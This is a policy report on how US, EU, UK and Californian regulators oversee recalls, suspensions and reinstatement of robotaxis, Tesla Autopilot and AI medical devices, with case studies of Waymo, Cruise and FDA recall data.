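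In a letter dated 6 May, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla how many crashes it had expected each part of the remedy to prevent, how it had tested the changes on people, and how far its cars had driven with and without the update. A regulator that had to approve the fix in advance would presumably have wanted these answers in December 2023. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". NHTSA has not reached that conclusion. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have closed the query it opened more than two and a half years earlier, and Autopilot has remained available to drivers throughout.

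### Waymo's repeated repairs

Waymo's cars have no driver who could be blamed for not paying attention. The company also owns the affected vehicles, so it doesn't have to write to owners or wait for them to accept an update. In its recall reports, Waymo lists the recalled product as its driving software, which US law treats as vehicle equipment.

| Date of report | Vehicles | Fault | What Waymo changed |
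|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Replaced the software with a release from November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars moved off again before a stopped school bus had finished | Stopped the software from putting "keep out of the way" ahead of staying still |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars could slow down but still enter flooded roads | Added weather limits and updated maps as an interim measure |
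| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones at speed | Improved recognition of the zones, gave them more weight and cut speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Remedy still in development when Waymo announced the recall |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Reportedly updated before the recall |

Companies now commonly repair software well before they file the recall report, as in the first row. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that the company had started replacing six months earlier. In the flooded-road case, every affected car had the interim limits by 20 April 2026, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed on 6 May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) is the source of the vehicle count for November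 2026. Another report put the count at 3,871.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. Neither feature would necessarily have looked dangerous on its own, but together they sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, because the software classed the car as blocking the bus.

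NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a bus in Atlanta, and Waymo's engineers found the cause the same month. Waymo's safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on 2 December to call this a recall, two weeks after updating the last car, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

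The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. The Robot Report found that five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. NHTSA's response shows how limited its powers are. Topka, who runs its defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

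Incidents continued after the recall. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, is examining cases in Austin from January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, and said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

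This is strong evidence that the cars went on passing school buses, but weaker evidence that the fix did nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas the later incidents came from a period of close to a year, when the fleet was growing. Some of them may also have a different cause, and the query is meant to establish whether they do. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If so, later updates may have helped, though a car can pass a bus without being cited.

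**Closed freeway lanes.** In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had put better procedures for closures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

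Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, five weeks after the second stop. It did not need approval from anyone outside the company to return them. Waymo reported these dates to NHTSA on 2 July in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

At least eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the risk, but within days three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes. Its cars had now driven into closed lanes after each of three fixes: new procedures, a recall remedy and a further update. Waymo filed the two November recalls on the 19th. The company said that driving into closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software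 recalls covering its robotaxis*.

### Approval first in the European Union

US vehicle makers certify for themselves that a new vehicle meets federal standards. Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an audit of the car's certification that same day, when the cars were already carrying passengers.

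In the European Union, a carmaker needs *type approval* before it can sell a new model. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a national approval authority certifies the type based on documents and tests, and the approval is valid in every member state. The carmaker then issues a certificate with each car confirming that it matches the approved type.

If an approved vehicle turns out to be dangerous, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it and inform the authority that granted the approval. Under Articles 51 and 52, national authorities must evaluate a vehicle they suspect of presenting a serious risk and require the maker to correct it. If the maker doesn't do enough, the authorities can restrict or prohibit sales and registrations, or have the vehicle withdrawn or recalled. Article 53 lets the European Commission impose measures across the Union. So an authority in one country can act against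 a car that another country approved, although the Commission may later find the national measure unjustified.

The maker must also tell the approval authority about changes to the details on which the approval is based. Under Articles 33 and 34, a minor change needs only a revision of the documents. A change that calls for new tests or alters the certificate needs an extension of the approval, and one too large for an extension needs a new approval.

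For software, these rules apply alongside UN Regulation No 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. It requires the maker to have an audited process for managing updates and to assess, before each release, whether the update affects anything covered by the approval. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing it. Otherwise, the maker can release the update much as it would in the United States. The maker therefore initially judges whether an update needs outside review, though the authority can inspect the maker's process for managing updates.

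An authority might have required new tests before Waymo changed how its cars predicted traffic in August 2025, but it is less clear that those tests would have included a car trying to get out of the way of a stationary school bus. Prior approval can also fail when a manufacturer deliberately deceives the authority. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in Europe whose software recognized the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The EU wrote Regulation 2018/858 largely in response to that scandal.

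### Fast repairs and slow checks

Speed is an advantage of the American system. Waymo began installing its school bus fix six days after approving it and finished twelve days later. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation took 28 months to lead to a recall, and its school bus investigation ran for more than a year before turning into a recall query. If NHTSA had to approve every repair, cars could run for months on software known to be faulty. Makers would also have a reason to save up small safety improvements for one large application.

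Leaving the repair to the maker works less well when the maker disputes the defect. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, chose the remedy itself and left one part of it switched off by default in cars already on the road. Waymo had more reason to get its repairs right because it owns its cars and depends on public trust, but it still misjudged the freeway problem more than once. In both cases, the later check relied on incidents on public roads to show whether the repair worked, which exposed other road users to a test they had not agreed to.

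The argument for speed supports releasing a repair quickly, but not quickly restoring a function that has already been switched off. Waymo's cars were not using freeways in early June 2026, so a few more weeks of outside review would have meant longer journeys and lost fares, but would not have left anyone using the faulty version. A rule could let makers install safety fixes at once but require outside review before they restore a function they had switched off because of a serious fault.

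The balance is harder to judge for Autopilot, which was never suspended. If it had been, owners could still have driven their cars themselves. Suspension would have prevented crashes only if people drive more safely without Autopilot, and NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data left the system's actual crash rate uncertain. Under US recall law, that uncertainty was a reason for NHTSA to keep investigating while people used Autopilot. A regulator that put the burden of proof on Tesla would have treated it as a reason to suspend the system.

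States can be stricter with robotaxis because some states require a permit to operate them. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days before the company filed its November recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

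## Suspending permits for driverless cars

Unlike NHTSA, California's DMV can take driverless cars off the road immediately, because nobody may run one on the state's public roads without its permit. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), and Cruise never got them back.

### Two permissions in California

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for *deployment*, which means public use outside a testing program. A deployment permit covers only specific vehicle models, areas, road types, speeds and hours. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport services.

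Waymo needed approval from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) when it added a new area and a new vehicle. The DMV approved the vehicle and the area, and the CPUC then approved an updated passenger safety plan, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). CBS News reported that Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to serve San Diego after the DMV had widened its permitted area.

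Either the DMV or the CPUC can stop a paid robotaxi service, and if both have stopped it, both must agree before it returns. Only the DMV can keep an empty driverless car off the road. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdictions as overlapping. The city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, and to let them expand in steps.

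### The order against Cruise

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath and traveled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again. This account comes from the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

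Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits eleven days later. Cruise's cars had kept driving for three weeks after the collision, partly because the DMV did not at first know what had happened.

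Suspensions were then governed by section 228.20 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations (13 CCR 228.20). The DMV relied on two of its grounds:

- **Unsafe performance.** The DMV could suspend a permit if it determined from the vehicles' performance that they were not safe for public operation. Its reasoning concerned the attempt to pull over and not the first impact. It concluded that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved in an incident.
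- **Misrepresentation.** The DMV could also suspend a permit if the maker had misrepresented safety information. It found that Cruise's omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars. Cruise could not have answered this finding by repairing the software.

A suspension on the performance ground can require little evidence. The DMV acted on a single incident and the possibility that other cars would behave the same way. That seems reasonable for software, since a whole fleet of robotaxis may repeat the same mistake, while one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how others drive.

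The DMV applied the same reasoning to Cruise's test cars. The car in the collision was operating under the deployment permit, but a second order (California DMV, 2023) also suspended the permit for driverless testing because the test cars might react in the same way. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place.

| | Deployment permit | Driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Unsafe performance; misrepresentation | Immediate danger to people on public roads; an omission that made testing an unreasonable risk |
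| Effect | Immediate | Immediate |
| Time to request a hearing | 5 days | 60 days |
| Does a request pause the suspension? | No | No |

The DMV had to provide a hearing on the deployment permit within 21 days of a written request. A company that made its request on the last possible day could therefore be suspended for almost four weeks before the hearing. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit.

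### An open test for the return

To get either permit back, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The DMV sent a form for requesting reinstatement with the deployment order. The form consists of one sentence making the request and spaces for a name, a signature and a date. It has no space for test results, a software version or an outside review.

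Neither the order nor the form specifies what evidence would be enough. The California DMV said publicly that it had given Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement, and it could still ask for evidence separately.

There is a good case for leaving the standard open. Few drafters would have thought to require a test for a car pulling over with someone underneath it. A fixed number of test miles would have been poor evidence, because a car could drive for years without meeting that situation again. Staged collisions with a dummy, or simulations of many similar crashes, would have been more informative, and an open standard allows the DMV to ask for them. It also lets the DMV consider a company's honesty, which driving tests can't measure.

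The drawback is that a company can't tell when it has done enough, and the public can't tell why the regulator was satisfied. An official under political pressure could accept weak evidence or keep asking for more, and outsiders would struggle to show that the decision was wrong.

The DMV could have avoided most of this without changing the rule. Once it knew what had gone wrong, it could have published a list of the evidence it wanted from Cruise, and later its reasons for accepting or rejecting that evidence. The standard could still have varied from case to case, but each company would have known what it had to show.

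### How the Cruise case ended

The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars on the same day the DMV issued its orders. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November 2023, it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a similar collision. Federal recall law allowed Cruise to install the software without approval, but doing so did not entitle Cruise to resume driverless service in California.

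Cruise also hired two outside firms to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. It found that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and had not described the part that officials missed. This makes deliberate concealment at the meeting less likely, but DMV officials left without knowing that the car had dragged someone.

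The two reviews addressed the two grounds for the suspension quite closely, and Cruise's chief executive and nine other senior staff had left by the time the reviews appeared. Together, these could plausibly have been the start of a case for reinstatement. The DMV would have had to decide how far to trust reviews that Cruise had commissioned and paid for.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC and $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine to resolve a federal prosecution over a false report. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told the authorities or left out, not for how the car drove.

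Meanwhile, Cruise began rebuilding its operations with people in the driver's seat. It returned to Phoenix in spring 2024, first with staff driving the cars themselves and then with staff supervising the software. In the fall it sent a few supervised cars to Sunnyvale and Mountain View in California. It could test there because the California DMV had not suspended its permit for testing with a safety driver.

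In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. It moved the technology into driver assistance for privately owned cars. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, Cruise "has lost" both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV does not appear to have restored either one.

Nobody therefore knows what "appropriate action" would have meant for Cruise. The suspension was formally temporary, but GM, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the business before it could operate normally again. The DMV's orders were probably not the only reason, since robotaxis were expensive and Waymo was ahead. Still, a suspension with no end date and no published conditions makes it harder for an owner to judge whether to keep investing.

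### Restricting part of a fleet

In August 2023, two months before the suspension, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

Rules adopted in April 2026 expressly allow the California DMV to limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which the cars operate, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text of the rules, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also lists limits on hours and types of road, and allows the DMV to require a test driver or support worker in the car. If the danger is imminent, a restriction can take effect immediately.

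The suspension rules have moved to section 228.24 and are now more graduated. For a general finding of unreasonable risk, the DMV must give 30 days' notice, and the manufacturer can get a hearing before the suspension begins. The DMV can still suspend a permit immediately for misrepresentation or an imminent hazard.

The DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system, and makers must send it a copy of each recall report the day they file it. The risk of suspension may give makers a reason to avoid calling a fault a safety defect, or to finish the repair before they file, as Waymo did with its school bus software.

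Other changes address the DMV's trouble in getting information from Cruise. The DMV can now formally request video and other records of an incident, and it can suspend a permit if the company fails to respond. However, the rules require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but not from after it. In the Cruise case, the key movement came after the collision, so the DMV would still have had to know to ask for that footage.

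The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The partial restriction covers both deployment and driverless testing, and it became public six days after it took effect, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

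Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in every market where it offered them, although the DMV has no authority outside California. It continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It also continued its service on other streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. A full suspension would have stopped that service because of a fault that appeared mainly on freeways.

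A partial restriction works well when a fault is confined to a place or condition that the regulator can name. The construction-zone fault fits that description fairly well, but failing to respond to police does not, because officers also direct traffic on city streets. Cruise's fault could have appeared on any street with pedestrians, so barring its cars from certain roads would have done little. Halving the fleet would have roughly halved how often the fault could occur, but each remaining car would have been just as dangerous.

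### Regaining a permit under the 2026 rules

The new rules specify much more evidence for a first permit than for a return. The figures below are for ordinary passenger vehicles:

| What the maker wants | What the rules require it to provide |
|---|---|
| A first deployment permit | 50,000 autonomous test miles, a description of its safety case, and data on crashes, hard braking and other problems |
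| Permission for a new type of road | 25,000 autonomous test miles and an updated description of its safety case |
| An end to a restriction | Data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies |
| An end to a suspension or revocation | A description of how it has addressed the deficiencies |

On this reading, the rules require more evidence from a maker adding freeways to its permit for the first time than from one that lost them after repeated failures. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the DMV lifts a stop only when it is satisfied, so it can insist on more evidence than the rules list, and because a maker returning to freeways has already driven many miles on them.

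The DMV considers whether the whole driving system poses an unreasonable risk when it decides whether to grant a first permit, but when it decides whether to reinstate a suspended one, it considers whether the manufacturer has addressed the deficiencies that led to the suspension. The reinstatement test does not clearly require anyone to check whether the repair has caused a new fault elsewhere in the system.

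The DMV can bring in outside experts to review a maker's safety case, and it can request an updated description at any time. But it dropped a proposal that would have required holders of driverless testing permits to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies had objected that "material" was unclear, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). After a repair, the DMV may therefore see the revised safety case only if it asks.

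Once the California DMV is satisfied with a company's repair, it must lift the suspension. This gives the company some protection if the DMV accepts the repair but would rather keep the cars off the road. The same duty applies to revocations, so a company whose permit has been revoked may not have to apply again from the beginning.

A company that thinks the DMV is being unreasonable can ask for a hearing, but the DMV's director or one of the department's own staff conducts it, and it covers only the grounds for the original suspension. The rules do not provide a separate hearing on whether the repair is good enough, so a company stuck at that stage would probably have to go to court.

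Waymo's earlier return to freeways shows how unclear responsibility can be. Waymo put its cars back on freeways in June 2026, reopened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix on 29 July, and said Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area would follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

It isn't clear whether the DMV had any part in that decision. Waymo's recall report attributes the May stop to the company's own safety committee, and *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) also says the company restricted its cars. In November, however, a DMV spokesperson said the new incidents had happened "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions", which could mean that the DMV had imposed a restriction in May and later lifted it. If it did, it accepted a repair that failed within months; otherwise, Waymo's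 cars returned to freeways without any authority deciding that they were ready.

The condition for Waymo's next return sounds stricter than the one for Cruise. The DMV's spokesperson said Waymo must demonstrate "effective corrective actions", whereas Cruise had to show "appropriate" ones. An action can be appropriate and still fail, as Waymo's summer update did, so the new wording suggests that the DMV will consider results, though it may only be the spokesperson's choice of words. The DMV has not said publicly how Waymo could prove effectiveness while its driverless cars are barred from freeways. In early December Waymo had no date for returning, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026).

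### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers a clearer standard for judging whether a suspended vehicle should return to the road. The transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the vehicle must be able to travel safely and lawfully without a person monitoring it. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

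The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the test or the company responsible for it fails in its duties. If a vehicle has failed the test, the decision to reinstate it would naturally depend on whether it now passes. That would mean assessing its driving as a whole, not only the repaired fault, which is more than California's rules clearly require. But "careful and competent" is a loose standard, and someone will have to decide how to measure a fleet against it after a rare type of crash.

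As in California, a company that wants to carry passengers may need a second permission. The Act creates a permit for automated passenger services, and a service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Local government can therefore veto a taxi-like service. San Francisco had no such power over Cruise and had to lobby the CPUC instead.

The Act is also stricter about information. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they require, and the offence is more serious if someone is killed or badly hurt as a result. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame. A British regulator in the DMV's position in October 2023 would have had a source of evidence other than the company, and the company would have had a stronger reason to describe the whole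 incident.

No British regulator has yet decided whether to reinstate a suspended permit under this system. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

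## Recalling and re-authorising medical devices that use AI

US medical device makers usually need permission before they start selling, as robotaxi companies do in California. But they handle repairs after a serious fault much as carmakers do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, almost never orders a device out of use, and hospitals can normally start using a corrected device before the FDA declares the recall over. The main exception is a correction that changes the device so much that the maker needs new permission to sell it.

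The same rules cover pacemakers, scanners and programs that only analyse data. The imaginary triage program, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, would probably count as a device because it helps diagnose disease.

### From voluntary recalls to mandatory orders

The FDA defines a recall as a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that violates the law seriously enough that the agency would otherwise take legal action. Under the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a correction can be a repair, a new label, an inspection or the monitoring of patients, as long as the device stays where it is. Updating the triage program over the internet or adding a sepsis warning to its instructions could therefore be a recall.

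Nearly all recalls are voluntary. The US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) sorts them by how they started:

| How the recall started | When this route applies | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| The maker found the fault and acted | At any time | 3,788 |
| The FDA told the maker about a violation, and the maker acted | The device breaks the law | 145 |
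| The FDA formally requested a recall, and the maker agreed | The device could injure or seriously deceive people, and the maker has not acted | 1 |
| The FDA ordered a recall | The device would probably cause death or serious harm | 0 |

The FDA puts each recall into one of three classes by how dangerous the device is. Class I means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Of the recalls GAO counted, 350 were in class I, 3,468 in class II and 116 in class III. (Confusingly, the FDA numbers devices the other way round, so a class III device is the riskiest kind.)

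Part 806 of the FDA's regulations requires a device maker to report a correction or removal within ten working days of starting it, if the aim is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may create one. The maker can therefore study a fault for months without having to report it under Part 806, whereas a carmaker's deadline starts when it decides that a defect exists. Separate rules still require device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions.

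Part 806 exempts changes that only improve a device's performance. This exemption is hard to apply to AI. If the firm retrains the triage program and the new version detects more sepsis, the firm could call the change an improvement or the removal of a risk. The firm makes that judgment first. It must keep a record of any correction it doesn't report, but the FDA would probably have to inspect the firm to see that record.

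The maker also writes the recall strategy, which sets out whom it will notify, whether the public needs a warning and how it will check that customers have acted. The maker can start the recall before the FDA reviews the strategy. The agency can recommend changes but, according to its officials, cannot impose them on a voluntary recall. The officials told GAO about one case in which a maker wanted to change a device's instructions but the FDA thought the device should be removed. The maker agreed to remove it after emails and several conference calls.

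That outcome may be typical. Three lawyers who advise device companies write in *Recalls* (Newberger, Mullen and Walsh, 2025) that, in their experience, makers usually find a solution the FDA can accept, partly because the agency can publish its own warning about a dangerous device. But when the FDA and the maker give hospitals conflicting information, the hospitals have to decide which to believe.

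If persuasion fails, the FDA can use section 518(e) of the federal device law, which Congress added in 1990. The procedure, set out in FDA's *21 CFR Part 810*, has four steps:

1. The FDA offers the maker a chance to consult. If it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm, it can order the maker to stop distribution at once and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using the device.
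2. The maker can ask for a hearing, which normally takes place within ten working days of the order, or for a written review.
3. The FDA has 15 working days after the hearing to confirm, change or cancel the order, or to extend it to a recall.
4. The maker proposes a strategy, and the FDA can rewrite it within seven working days.

A recall order could therefore take five weeks, but hospitals would have been told at the start to stop using the device. This process is much faster than NHTSA's for cars.

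The FDA has used its power to order a device recall only four times, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and last did so in 1992. Makers almost always recall a device before the FDA has to order it, and officials told GAO that the mandatory procedure takes a lot of time and staff. The legal threshold is probably not the main reason the FDA rarely uses the power. It looks high, since the regulation defines a "reasonable probability" as "more likely than not", but class I recalls also require a "reasonable probability", and the FDA put 350 recalls in that class in five years without ordering any of them.

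For software, the regulation's definition also leaves open whether the probability of harm is measured per patient or across all patients. The triage program might be very unlikely to harm any one patient and still be more likely than not to kill someone across forty hospitals. If the probability is measured per patient, the FDA could hardly ever act against a program that is right most of the time.

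Another power would let the FDA judge the repair itself. Under section 518(b) (*Notification and other remedies* in the U.S. Code), the agency can require a plan to repair, replace or refund a device, and can reject the plan if it would not remove the risk. It must first offer a hearing and establish that a warning would not be enough. It also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the device was badly designed or made by the standards of its time, and that careless installation or use by others did not cause the risk. A maker of AI software could dispute either of these last two points, by arguing that nobody then knew how to prevent such errors or that the hospital had used the program on the wrong patients.

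### What it takes to close a recall

The FDA begins with a *health hazard evaluation*, which determines the recall's class. Its staff consider whether anyone has been hurt, who is most at risk, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. They do not assess the quality of the correction at this stage. The evaluation took an average of 32 business days for class I recalls in 2024, down from 45 in 2020.

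The next step is the *effectiveness check*, in which the maker contacts customers to confirm that they received the recall notice and acted on it. The recall strategy determines whether the maker contacts all of them, a sample as small as 2%, or none. Despite the name, the check does not test whether the correction works. For the triage program, it would show that the hospitals had installed the new version, which the firm could probably see from its own servers, but not that the new version recognised sepsis.

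When the maker believes it has finished the recall, it asks the FDA to terminate it. FDA staff then mark the recall as completed, based on the maker's statement. To terminate it, the agency must decide that the maker has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device in line with the recall strategy, and that it can reasonably assume this work is complete. For class I recalls, specialists in the FDA's device centre must also agree.

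The test for ending a mandatory order is closer to a test of whether the device is safe. The FDA may end such an order once the maker has corrected the device so that using it "would not cause serious, adverse health consequences or death". But the regulation also allows the FDA to end the order once the maker has taken all reasonable steps to notify users and to verify that they know to stop using the device. Congress has also told the agency to develop detailed criteria for judging whether a correction was effective, and to document its basis for each termination. Those duties, in the section of the U.S. Code after the recall powers, also cover voluntary recalls that makers must report.

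Termination is not the return decision for a device that the maker corrects in place. The hospitals could go back to the triage program on the day they installed the update, and the FDA might close the recall years later. GAO's figures for the 1,408 recalls that the agency had terminated give an idea of the gap:

| Recall class | Recalls terminated | Average business days from start to termination | Average business days from completion to termination |
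|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98 | 632 | 263 |
| II | 1,252 | 479 | 269 |
| III | 58 | 396 | 248 |

The average class I recall thus stayed open for about two and a half years, including about a year after the maker considered its work finished. The true averages are probably longer, because the table leaves out the 62% of recalls in GAO's sample that were still ongoing. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion. GAO allowed 90 business days, which is longer than three months, and the FDA still missed the goal in 74% of cases.

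FDA officials told GAO that a lack of staff led them to put terminating recalls on the "back burner" and often to skip reading makers' progress reports and checking recalls in person. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 then stopped the agency from filling three new recall posts. Newberger and colleagues expect that staff departures in 2025, which GAO's figures don't cover, made the shortage worse.

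The delay makes the public record hard to interpret, although hospitals can still use a corrected device. An open recall may mean that the fault remains, that some customers have not responded or that the FDA has not yet reviewed the file. One trade association told GAO that patients may choose a less helpful treatment because a device has an open recall. Newberger and colleagues add that an open recall can worry potential buyers of the company that makes the device.

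In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. Two days later the maker sent customers new advice on what to do if the airway became blocked. The FDA classified the recall as class I that September. In January 2024 the maker announced updated instructions for use, and in July it told customers to stop using the tubes and remove them. By then it had received 77 complaints, dating back to March 2020, of problems ranging from weak breathing to brain injury and death. As of July 2025 the recall was still open.

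The tube contains no AI, but a maker of AI software would go through the same process. Hospitals kept using the tube for almost two years, relying on advice that proved inadequate. No rule required the maker to prove in advance that the advice would work, and the evidence that it did not came from users' complaints. GAO's account does not establish how many of the 77 complaints came after the first warning, so we can't tell how much harm removing the tube earlier would have prevented.

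### When the corrected software needs new clearance

A maker that has corrected its software must also consider whether the new version is still the device the FDA allowed it to sell. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Riskier devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route.

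A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change requires one and keeps its reasons on file if it decides against filing. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker generally doesn't need new clearance for a change that only returns the device to the specification the agency last cleared.

The source of a fault can therefore affect whether the fix needs review. Suppose the triage program recognised sepsis well when the FDA cleared it, and a later programming error made it ignore patients' temperatures. Removing the error restores the cleared version, so the firm can release the fix without a new application. Now suppose the program was always poor at recognising sepsis because its training data contained few cases. Retraining would create a program the FDA has never assessed, and the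 firm would probably need new clearance if the rankings changed much.

The second kind of fault is more typical of machine learning. A firm that must wait for clearance of a retrained version may leave the old one in use with a warning, or withdraw the program from hospitals that depend on it. But a new 510(k) review would let someone outside the firm check whether retraining had made the program worse at something else.

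### Approving changes in advance

Since it first floated the idea in 2019, the FDA has developed a way for makers of AI devices to get some changes approved before they need them. A *predetermined change control plan* is part of the original application, or of a later one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The agency's recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts:

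- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the maker will manage data, retrain the model and measure its performance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the maker will limit the risks.

The triage firm might propose to retrain its program every six months on data from new hospitals. Its protocol could require each new version to rank at least 95% of a fixed set of sepsis cases correctly and to do no worse than the previous one on heart attacks, strokes and serious injuries. If a version failed either test, the firm could not release it under the plan.

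Such a plan can cover a fix after an incident if the plan describes that change and the fix passes the tests in the plan's protocol. Retraining the program on more sepsis cases would fit the example. A new rule that sends every patient with a fever to a nurse would not, because it changes how the program works in a way the FDA has not considered. Some modifications still need a new submission even when a device has a plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

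Serious incidents often reveal faults that nobody foresaw, so many fixes will fall outside the plans that makers wrote beforehand. If the firm released the faulty version under its plan, the protocol's tests missed the fault, so passing them again would be weak evidence that it is gone. The firm would need to add a test built from data on the patients the program ranked wrongly, and changing the protocol might require the FDA's agreement.

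A plan removes only the need for a new application for permission to sell. If the firm updates the program to reduce a risk to health, it still has to report the correction under Part 806, and the FDA may treat the update as a recall.

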